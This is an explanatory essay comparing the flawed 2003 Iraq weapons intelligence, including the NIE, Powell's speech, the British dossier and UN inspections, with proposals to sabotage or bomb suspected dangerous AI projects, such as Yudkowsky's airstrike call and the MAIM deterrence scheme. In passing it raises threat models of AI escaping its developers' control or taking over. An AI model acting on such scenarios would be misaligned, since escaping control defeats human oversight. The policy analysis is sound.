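# Iraq 2003 and the evidence needed before coercing a suspected AI project

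## Why is the Iraq war cited in debates about stopping dangerous AI projects?

In March 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and a few allies invaded Iraq. Their leaders justified the war mainly by claiming that Saddam Hussein's government held chemical and biological weapons and was working towards nuclear ones (together called weapons of mass destruction, or WMD). Much of the evidence was secret, specialists inside the US government disputed parts of it, and the weapons did not exist. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose that governments prepare to sabotage foreign AI projects they judge too dangerous to let finish, and to bomb them as a last resort. A government that followed this advice would rely, as in 2003, on what its intelligence services believed about work in places they could not freely enter.

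Coercion means making another party stop or change a course of action by imposing or threatening harm. It includes export bans, sanctions, cyber sabotage and missile strikes, whose effects on an innocent target would differ enormously. A suspected AI project is an effort to build AI that an outside government believes, but has not established, is dangerous. The government may fear that the makers will lose control of the system, or that they will keep control and gain too much power over everyone else.

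A government facing a suspected AI project can fail to act when the project is dangerous (a false negative) or act when it is not (a false positive). A Federation of American Scientists commentary on *Failing Intelligence*, a book about the British side of the Iraq affair, describes the first error as a normal hazard of intelligence work and going to war over a "phantom threat" as deeply disturbing. Many advocates of coercing AI projects would consider the false negative worse, because they think a single missed project could end in subjugation or human extinction.

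### The Iraq case, 1991 to 2004

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early in 1991. Saddam Hussein's forces had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, so people had reason to fear what he might do with other weapons of mass destruction (WMD). After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up all its WMD and let inspectors confirm that it had. The inspectors soon uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme that was larger and more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had believed, which gave their analysts a reason to distrust reassuring evidence about Iraq from then on.

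Inspectors worked in Iraq for seven years, despite much Iraqi obstruction, while the country was under heavy economic sanctions. They left in December 1998, just before a four-day US and British bombing campaign, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years. During that time, outside governments had to judge Iraq's weapons work from satellite pictures, intercepted communications, purchasing records and defectors' stories.

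On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but during 2002 the administration of George W. Bush argued that a hostile state with weapons of mass destruction was a risk the country could no longer accept. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a joint written judgement, called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, on evidence that later proved thin, misread or invented. Congress authorised the use of force the same month.

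The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations, offered it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Inspectors resumed work in Iraq on 27 November and withdrew less than four months later, on 18 March 2003. The invasion began two days after that, without a further resolution expressly authorising it.

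The coalition then sent its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, with free access to sites, documents and captured officials. Charles Duelfer's final report for the group, published in autumn 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The searchers found some chemical munitions from before 1991, but no stockpiles or active programmes of the kind the agencies had described. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, so the agencies had some grounds for their view of his intentions but were wrong about what he possessed. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President* (2005), published that March by a presidential commission on US intelligence about WMD, covers the failure in Iraq as its first case study, before Libya and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

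Several agencies contributed to these judgements, and their knowledge differed considerably. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) led the American assessment, and its director, George Tenet, also headed the US intelligence community. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), a much smaller office of analysts who serve the Secretary of State, dissented on the nuclear question. The Energy Department runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and employs engineers with first-hand knowledge of uranium enrichment. Its experts rejected a central piece of the technical evidence for a revived nuclear programme.

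In 1999 the Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) to check Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Swedish diplomat Hans Blix led it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear questions. Both had inspectors in Iraq in the last months before the war, but the decision to invade was up to governments, which relied mainly on their own intelligence agencies.

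### Who proposes coercing AI projects, and what would trigger it

The best-known call for force against an AI project comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a likely cause of human extinction. On 29 March 2023, TIME published his response to an open letter of the same day, whose signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought they were asking for too little.

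In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky instead proposed shutting down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. States would agree on a limit on the computing power anyone could use in a training run, lower it as training methods improved, track every GPU sold and exempt nobody, including militaries. To enforce the moratorium, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting conflict between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He later denied that he had called for the first use of nuclear weapons.

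The condition Yudkowsky attached to the strike is "If intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster". Under this rule, the accuser has to show only that a cluster exists and is too big, not that a particular AI system is dangerous. Iraq was under a rule of the same form after 1991, since the Security Council had banned its weapons of mass destruction outright, and intelligence agencies still wrongly concluded that the weapons existed. Iraq had at least accepted the ban as a term of the ceasefire, whereas Yudkowsky's rule targets a country that never signed the agreement.

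In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more elaborate scheme in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

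The argument starts with a state whose rival is about to build such a system. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of it, the rival might develop weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence, and other states could put little trust in a promise of peaceful use. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. Other states therefore have a motive to stop the project in both cases. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defence of the scheme against its critics, argues that they also have the means. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A government that expects its rivals to wreck the project has less reason to begin it.

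The measures escalate in steps. States first spy on each other's projects. They can then covertly degrade a training run so that the resulting model is worse, and move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique, accepts that gradual escalation gives the other side chances to back down, but doubts that the early steps would achieve much. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 per cent of those within its reach. If sabotage merely delays a rival that expects to dominate the world, the deterring state has to threaten something worse.

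MAIM's main red line is what its proponents call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human researchers in the loop and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs working this way. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that disruption would then "clearly be warranted", and they cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave almost no time to check a suspicion. MIRI adds that AI takes over research work gradually, so a developer could approach full automation in steps too small for anyone to call a violation. There is a separate dispute over whether outsiders could see the line being crossed at all, which gives AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability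 Problem* its title.

Yudkowsky's trigger, a large computing cluster, is comparatively easy to find, but the cluster may be doing harmless work. The MAIM trigger, fully automated research, is much closer to the feared danger but much harder to establish from abroad. MIRI prefers early red lines, drawn around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, because states could monitor them in practice. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Earlier lines would also produce more false positives, because more harmless projects would cross them.

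### Forecast or recommendation

The MAIM paper both predicts sabotage and advises it, which matters for the comparison with Iraq. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the paper's descriptive claim (great powers will threaten each other's projects) from its normative one (governments should try to make that standoff likelier and more stable). The institutions behind the paper also present it both ways. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* predicts that rivals would threaten or use sabotage, then uses the word "propose" to introduce MAIM as a regime. A statement from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund refers to recommendations that policymakers must put into action.

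Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads in AI and China responds. He estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone got superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance of Chinese attacks that set American AI back by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is roughly 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they give some reason to take the prospect of sabotage seriously while thinking it less likely than not.

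Others doubt that governments would go that far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but calls it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed opponent over an activity that looks harmless. Iraq, by contrast, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If this doubt is justified, projects in weaker countries are the most exposed to open force, and coercion between the great powers would mostly stay covert.

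Some writers would instead remove the motive for attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to dominate them, so that they do not resort to war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to MAIM, also relies on mutual restraint, with assurance and resilience in place of threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which analyses a "Threat of Sabotage" regime similar to MAIM, warns that even if the standoff holds, states could still build AI that escapes their control.

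### Prevention and pre-emption

The invasion of Iraq was preventive, meaning that it was aimed at a threat that might arise later, rather than pre-emptive, meaning aimed at an attack believed to be imminent. No government claimed to know that Iraq was about to attack, although the Bush administration's national security strategy of September 2002 used the language of pre-emption. The distinction matters because far more people accept a right to strike first against an army that is about to attack than against a country that might one day be dangerous.

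The same ambiguity between prevention and pre-emption has appeared in the AI debate. The Center for AI Safety newsletter speaks of "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a rival with sole access to superintelligence would be an imminent threat to every other state's existence, so trying to gain it can itself count as an act of war. By the ordinary definitions, however, a strike on an unfinished training run is preventive, because the run is not an attack. Calling the strike pre-emptive requires accepting that the finished system would leave rivals no later chance to respond, which is one of the contested forecasts that the case for coercion depends on.

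### Shlegeris on Iraq and AI policy

The fullest statement of the parallel is *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a July 2025 forum essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He says he is not an expert on the war. He focuses on how the policy of invading Iraq won out, starting with the factions around Bush before September 2001. One faction, which he associates with Vice President Dick Cheney, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and the think-tank Project for the New American Century, wanted to use American power to topple hostile regimes. Secretary of State Colin Powell and his department were wary of acting without allies. Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy, and no faction was dominant.

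The attacks of 11 September did not implicate Iraq, but they fit the general outlook of people who already wanted Saddam Hussein gone and made their case much easier to argue. Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster well short of extinction could have a similar effect. A serious misuse of AI might bring to power people whose real worry is an intelligence explosion or an AI takeover. They might then adopt extreme measures only loosely connected to the event, or carry them out badly. His warning is directed at his own community, which shares those worries. A commenter on his essay concluded that people should invest now in clear plans for governing AI after such a shock.

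He explains the mistake about the weapons in two stages. Officials convinced themselves through confirmation bias and political pressure, perhaps overcorrecting for having underestimated Iraq before 1991. People outside the administration then deferred to it too readily, because much of its evidence was classified and they assumed it was better than what they could see. This history is incomplete. Another reader objected beneath the essay that it leaves out oil, and it also omits that removing Saddam Hussein had been declared US policy since a 1998 law, though not by invasion. The point about deference holds despite these omissions, and it applies directly to AI, since the evidence about a foreign AI project would be at least as secret.

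In the debate over MAIM, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the risk is real, but reply that it comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, whose inspections and agreed steps are meant to reduce it. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not settle how good the intelligence must be before a state escalates.

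They are more definite about a rival that hardens its project against attack and dismisses demands for transparency as pressure on it rises. Other states, they write, will then have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Many officials interpreted Iraq's refusal of inspections after 1998 in much the same way. Shlegeris offers another explanation, which is that Saddam Hussein wanted his regional enemies to stay unsure of what he had, and gained politically at home by resisting inspections he regarded as a violation of Iraq's sovereignty. A government with a harmless AI project could have similar reasons to keep foreigners out, and could also have commercial secrets to protect.

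## What were the public and legislators not told?

The US intelligence agencies completed their classified estimate of Iraq's weapons on 1 October 2002. Three days later they gave the public a shorter white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Most of the estimate's doubts and dissents stayed secret until the White House released excerpts in July 2003, four months after the invasion began. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints those excerpts, so anyone can check them against the white paper.

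Officials made the white paper by merging declassified parts of the estimate with an earlier draft. The agencies had started that draft in May 2002 at the request of the National Security Council, months before Congress asked for an estimate. This history comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004, which the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* summarises. Hasty merging may have caused some of the differences between the white paper and the estimate, but after a year's investigation, committee staff still could not explain how the main ones had come about.

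### The two texts compared

| Subject | Classified estimate, 1 October | White paper's key judgements, 4 October |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge | The agencies "lack specific information on many key aspects" | "Baghdad hides large portions" of its efforts |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, with "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred" tonnes |
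| Nuclear weapons | Iraq does not yet have any | Iraq "probably" does not yet have any |
| Aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy | "Compelling evidence" of uranium enrichment to most agencies; the Energy Department and INR disagree | "Of significant concern"; most specialists suspect enrichment, "some" disagree |
| Drones | Probably meant for biological agents; the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably meant for biological agents |
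| Biological attack | Possible by bomb, missile, sprayer or covert operative | The same, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Confidence levels | High, moderate or low for eight judgements | None |

The most common change was removing "we judge" and "we assess", which turned opinions into statements of fact. Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they did this "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. That may explain the missing pronouns, but not why the white paper left out the agencies' admission that they knew little about the chemical stockpile. The white paper also added words about the US homeland, and a committee aide said that neither Tenet nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had inserted them.

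The white paper's main text is somewhat more careful than its opening summary. It includes the full range of 100 to 500 tonnes and a concession that specific information on many aspects of the programmes "is yet to be uncovered". But this wording suggests that the information existed and Iraq was hiding it, whereas the agencies had written that they lacked it.

The white paper disclosed that specialists disagreed about whether the aluminium tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges or conventional weapons, and it dropped the phrase "compelling evidence", but it concealed who the dissenters were. Readers could not tell that "some" specialists included the Energy Department's own enrichment experts. They read that all experts agreed the tubes "could be used" for enrichment. This was narrowly true, but INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, had accepted the Energy Department's view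 that the tubes were poorly suited to it. Similarly, "most analysts" hid that the dissenter on drones was the Air Force, which had the main responsibility for judging that technology.

A confidence level is the label with which analysts show how well supported they think a judgement is, which differs from how probable the judged thing is. Publishing the intelligence agencies' confidence levels would have had mixed effects. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, so the public would have seen a strong endorsement of a false claim. They had low confidence in their judgements about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share the weapons with al-Qaeda. The administration's argument that Iraq endangered Americans at home depended on those questions.

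The public key judgements also left out what the agencies thought would provoke an attack. In the classified estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq seemed for now to be stopping short of terrorism against the United States, for fear of strengthening the American case for war. They expected it to attempt attacks if Saddam Hussein believed his regime faced an imminent or unavoidable threat to its survival. On this view, an invasion was the event most likely to cause the attack it was meant to prevent. Some of this reached the public before Congress voted, in a CIA letter on Iraq's intentions that the New York Times printed on 9 October (Chaim Kaufmann, *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, 2004).

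The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. Its vice-chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. This is slightly too strong, since the public key judgements also omitted some alarming material, such as the assessment that there was an even chance Iraq's biological programme included smallpox. The criticism has a more serious limit, because the classified text was itself wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the same committee's finding that the classified text's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. Both versions stated without a hedge that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Publishing the full text would have shown people that the nuclear claim was disputed, but would probably have left them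 believing in the other weapons.

### What Congress could have read

Unlike the public, every member of Congress could read the classified estimate in the days before the vote. *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, a FactCheck.org article, reports that few read all 92 pages, but nobody knows exactly how many did.

The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, a survey made before the 2008 presidential election, gives the best count of senators who read the whole estimate before voting. Twenty-two said they had. Another 38 had not or could not remember, and the rest declined to comment or did not reply. The Washington Post had reported in 2004 that only six senators read it, citing logs that readers had to sign, but the committee later said that no such record existed. A former senior intelligence staff member was certain that the number was below ten. The figure of 22 relies on senators'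 own recollections, gathered when it had become embarrassing not to have read the document. The Hill did not survey the House of Representatives.

Senators who read the estimate voted both ways. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, voted against the war resolution and cited the dissents by the State and Energy departments, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Patrick Leahy also read it and voted no. Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons, and Joseph Biden said he had read it before voting for the resolution. Many others relied on staff memos and secret briefings from Tenet, Powell and Rumsfeld. John Kerry said he had not needed the full report because he "got it from them straight".

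Senators could find the main disagreement, INR's dissent on the nuclear programme, at the end of the key judgements without reading all 92 pages. The Senate passed the resolution by 77 votes to 23 on 11 October, and 296 members of the House voted for it. Many supporters gave the nuclear threat as a main reason. Kaufmann reports that more than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October, and that none of them questioned the administration's claims about that threat or about Saddam Hussein's intentions. Legislators therefore failed partly because of secrecy, but also because they did not use the access they had.

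### Powell's speech of 5 February 2003

By February 2003 UN inspectors were back in Iraq, and the United States was trying to persuade the Security Council that inspections were not working. Powell spoke for about 90 minutes, showing satellite photographs and playing recordings of intercepted calls. He told the Council that his statements were "not assertions" but "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence" (ReliefWeb, *Powell presents US case to Security Council of Iraq's failure to disarm*). The US military's news service reported that he also said he could not tell them everything the United States knew (Rhem 2003, *Powell at U.N.*). Listeners could reasonably infer that the secret evidence was even stronger.

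Powell (2003), in *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons and called that estimate conservative. Four months earlier, the agencies had described 500 tonnes only as a possibility. Powell acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes, but did not mention that his own department's intelligence bureau was among the dissenters. He described mobile biological laboratories built into trucks. After the invasion, searchers found two trucks that matched this description, but Kaufmann writes that they made gas for weather balloons.

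Powell also claimed that Iraq was sheltering Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a militant he linked to al-Qaeda. He said Baghdad had an agent at the top of Ansar al-Islam, an Islamist group in northern Iraq. Ansar wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein and operated in territory he did not control. A senior US official later admitted that nobody knew whether the agent influenced the group or only informed on it. In January 2004 Powell conceded that he had seen no "concrete evidence" of a connection between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

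Commentators immediately disagreed about what Powell had needed to prove. Phillips (2003), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Powell's U.N. Speech*, argued that Powell did not have to show that Iraq possessed weapons, because Resolution 1441 required Iraq to cooperate and evidence of non-cooperation was enough. Cirincione (2003), in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, agreed that Powell had documented deception but thought most governments had heard no new evidence that the danger was urgent. Phillips put the burden of proof on Iraq, while Cirincione asked whether the evidence justified a war. Iraq had little opportunity to meet either test in the Council chamber. Its ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri (2003), complained in a letter that its representative had been allowed seven minutes to answer.

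### The British dossier

Tony Blair's government had published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. It relied on the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces Britain's agreed intelligence assessments. Joshua Rovner, a scholar of intelligence, writes in an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that Blair's staff knew about gaps in the evidence and worried that the dossier would look like a string of assertions. Daniel Pruce, a communications official, suggested issuing it in the JIC's name because this would be "more interesting to the media". He also advised stressing more heavily that unsupported claims came from intelligence. Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

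The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Newspapers took it to mean that British bases in Cyprus were within range. The intelligence came second-hand from a single source. It was thought to concern short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not explain this. Lord Butler's official review of the intelligence concluded in July 2004 that the claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it referred to. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he did find that the dossier could have led readers to believe the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry into the war concluded in 2016 that both the dossier and Blair's statement to Parliament had presented Iraq's capabilities with unjustified certainty.

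The British text was less alarming about nuclear weapons than many American speeches. Kaufmann quotes its assessment that Iraq could not build a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective, and would need at least five years if they failed.

### Who was to blame?

The WMD Commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the agencies had not made or changed any judgement because of political pressure. In 2004, the Senate committee had also found no evidence of such pressure. But the commission had authority to examine only the agencies, not how policymakers used their work. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objects that the commissioners did not question the president or Vice President Cheney, and so could not know what happened in Cheney's repeated meetings with CIA officials.

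The same critique cites contrary evidence from the commission's report. Two CIA analysts lost their posts after they challenged the claims about mobile laboratories and chemical production. Because this happened after the invasion, it shows managers resisting a correction rather than distorting the original estimate. The report has more direct evidence about 2002 from a senior intelligence officer, who said that the Energy Department's agreement, despite its doubts about the tubes, that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme "made sense politically but not substantively". Carnegie also asks why the same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001. Possible explanations include political pressure and analysts' own greater fear of missing a threat after September 2001.

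Rovner offers a way to reconcile the official findings with the analysts' complaints. He defines politicisation as manipulating intelligence to reflect policy preferences, and distinguishes open bullying from subtler signals about which conclusions are welcome. In 2002 policymakers repeatedly asked analysts about the same issues, and some analysts came to suspect that only one answer was acceptable. An analyst in that position might truthfully deny that anyone had ordered a change to their conclusions. Rovner adds that publishing the judgements made the error harder to correct, because the agencies could then revise them only by publicly admitting they had been wrong.

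Kaufmann places the blame mainly on the White House. He accuses it of threat inflation, which he identifies by any of four signs:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible
- worst-case assertions on many questions that have little to do with each other
- looser standards for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred the weapons from Saddam Hussein's hostility and his hostility from the weapons

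He counts forty caveats or dissents that the administration kept secret when it released part of the estimate. He also describes how a White House official, Robert Joseph, pressed the CIA's Alan Foley over a report that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. Foley said the report was not credible, but eventually agreed that the British had once reported the claim. Bush attributed it to them in his January 2003 State of the Union address.

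Kaufmann goes too far in denying that the intelligence agencies' mistakes caused the errors, since the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iraq had weapons it did not have. He is more convincing on how officials chose which of the agencies' findings to use. In September 2002 Bush stated flatly that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. A Defense Intelligence Agency report circulating at the time said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons.

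In June 2008 the Senate committee, by then under Democratic control, published a comparison of officials' statements with the intelligence, which the WMD Commission had not been asked to make. The committee found that intelligence generally supported the statements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme, but that officials had not conveyed the agencies' disagreements about the nuclear programme. It also found that intelligence did not support officials' suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and contradicted the claim that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give terrorists weapons for attacks on the United States. Most of the committee's Republicans opposed the report.

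The main defence of the administration is that its members believed what they said. Joseph Stieb's 2023 review of the scholarship, *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who saw "little reason to doubt" that Bush and his colleagues sincerely thought Iraq had active weapons programmes. Few analysts knew the truth, even in countries that opposed the war, and Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years. This defence is a good answer to the charge that officials invented the weapons, but a weaker one to the charge that they inflated the threat, because people can exaggerate the evidence for a claim they sincerely believe.

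### Were the weapons the motive?

If officials wanted the war for other reasons, better intelligence might not have stopped them. Stieb divides historians and political scientists into two schools. The security school, led by the historian Melvyn Leffler, holds that the United States went to war mainly to protect itself from weapons of mass destruction and terrorism after the September 11 attacks. The hegemony school, whose members include Ahsan Butt and the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar, holds that it went to war mainly to preserve and extend American dominance, and that the weapons were largely a pretext.

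Pillar calls concern about the weapons "at most a subsidiary motivator" and argues that the administration used the intelligence process to gather support for regime change. Tenet wrote in his memoir that he doubted the weapons were even the main cause of the war, and called them "the public face put on it". Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on the weapons as the one reason "everyone could agree on". That remark fits both schools, since people with several real motives may also choose to emphasise in public the one they share.

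The security school, which attributes the war to fear of Iraq's weapons, has difficulty explaining why the United States chose Iraq over North Korea, whose programme was more advanced. If the aim was dominance, as the hegemony school holds, it is hard to see why the war did not come in 1998, when the inspectors left. Stieb suggests that the hegemony school may explain the choice of target and the security school the timing. He thinks the hegemony school probably has more adherents among scholars. He does not expect new documents to end the dispute, because Leffler and Butt have drawn opposite conclusions from the same letters between Blair and Bush.

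If the security school is right, stricter rules of evidence might have prevented the war. Leffler thinks Bush remained undecided until January 2003, so a more accurate picture could still have influenced his decision. Admitting the uncertainty would probably not have been enough, because an honest analyst in late 2002 would still have thought Iraq likely had some chemical or biological weapons, and the administration no longer accepted risks it had tolerated before September 2001. The rules would also have had to specify how strong the evidence must be before a government may act on it.

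If the hegemony school is right, such rules could not have changed what the leaders wanted but might have denied them political support. The few polls that asked about invading Iraq to spread democracy, free its people or safeguard oil found only small minorities in favour, and Kaufmann infers that the administration probably needed the threat claims to win political backing. A rule that Congress or allied governments enforced could therefore have blocked the war, but one that the White House applied to itself would have done little. The same would be true of a government that cited safety but wanted to hold back a rival's AI industry for commercial or military reasons. Some legislators drew a similar conclusion, including Gordon Smith, a Republican senator who had voted for the war. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data* that there was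 now "a greater burden of proof" on anyone who proposed pre-emptive action.

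## What did the weapons inspectors find, and why did it not prevent the war?

UNMOVIC and the IAEA inspected Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, giving governments a source of evidence they had lacked for almost four years. The inspectors found banned missiles and a few remnants of old programmes, but no active effort to make weapons of mass destruction. Blix and ElBaradei reported this to the Security Council before the war, but said their work was unfinished.

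### How the inspections worked

Inspectors arrived without warning. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that Iraq almost always let them in promptly, and that he had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where inspectors were going. At sites familiar from the 1990s, a team recorded what each building was for, checked equipment earlier inspectors had tagged, took samples and questioned the staff. Some teams used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried rooms. In mid-February, about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors and 15 IAEA inspectors were in Iraq. Iraq had at times sent five minders with each inspector, but in January it agreed to keep the ratio to about one to one.

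Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before, and 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new.

Nuclear work tends to leave radioactive traces, and the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* describes how inspectors searched for them. They tested water, sediment and plants from Iraq's main rivers, ran three air samplers, and drove a vehicle with radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometres around factories, barracks and towns. The river survey was sensitive enough to detect isotopes Iraq was allowed to use in medicine, so the absence of suspicious traces was some evidence against secret nuclear work. UNMOVIC had collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples by mid-February, and those it had tested were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

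The IAEA also sent customs investigators and computer forensic specialists into trading companies and the purchasing offices of state factories. They copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data to work out what Iraq had been buying.

Interviews were the weakest part of the method. UNMOVIC asked to see 54 Iraqi scientists in private, and only 14 of those interviews took place. One of the others failed because the scientist brought a companion and suggested that the companion sit in, according to a daily log that the IAEA (2003) published. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose, but only two agreed to talk alone and without a tape recorder, and even those two had to live under Saddam Hussein's government afterwards.

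### ElBaradei's findings on the nuclear programme

ElBaradei presented the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Council on 7 March. Its most detailed finding was about the aluminium tubes that most US agencies had linked to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but its specifications seemed stricter than a simple rocket needed. The inspectors traced those specifications through design papers, purchasing records and committee minutes. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and successive committees had changed them because the Iraqi copies worked badly.

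*Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, an essay for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, identifies the original as the Medusa, an Italian rocket fired from aircraft. Robert Kelley, the American who wrote it, was the IAEA team's deputy for analysis. He writes that the CIA had asked the US Army's experts on ground weapons whether the tubes could be for a rocket. They replied that ground-launched rockets did not need tubes of such a high specification, apparently unaware that Iraq was adapting an air-launched one.

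The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to be able to redesign them for that use. This was better evidence than just failing to find centrifuges would have been, because the inspectors had another explanation for the purchase, supported by records that began years before the dispute.

Iraq had also bought high-strength magnets, which centrifuges need for their bearings. The inspectors found them in missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones, and none of the twelve designs that Iraq declared would have worked directly in a centrifuge. This finding was less complete because Iraq might still be able to make its own magnets. It had signed a contract in 2001 for a production line, which it had not received, and ElBaradei thought its engineers probably knew how to make suitable magnets,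 so he proposed to keep watching.

The claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger rested on documents that several governments gave to the IAEA. The inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from the Niger government and concluded that the documents were forged. According to Kelley, the inspectors waited several months for the documents and then needed only hours to see that they were fake. The IAEA acknowledged that a forged contract did not prove that Iraq had never tried to buy uranium.

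ElBaradei concluded that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Iraq's industry had decayed, and fewer than a third of the country's former centrifuge researchers still worked at the company that succeeded their old organisation. Kelley writes that the team already knew "at a very high level of confidence" that there was no programme. The agency was more cautious in its formal reports, and said it needed another two to three months before it could give the Council a credible assurance.

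### Blix's more mixed account

ElBaradei had an easier starting point than Blix. When inspectors left in 1998, the IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues, only questions about the history of Iraq's nuclear programme. UNMOVIC inherited a long list of chemical and biological weapons that nobody could account for.

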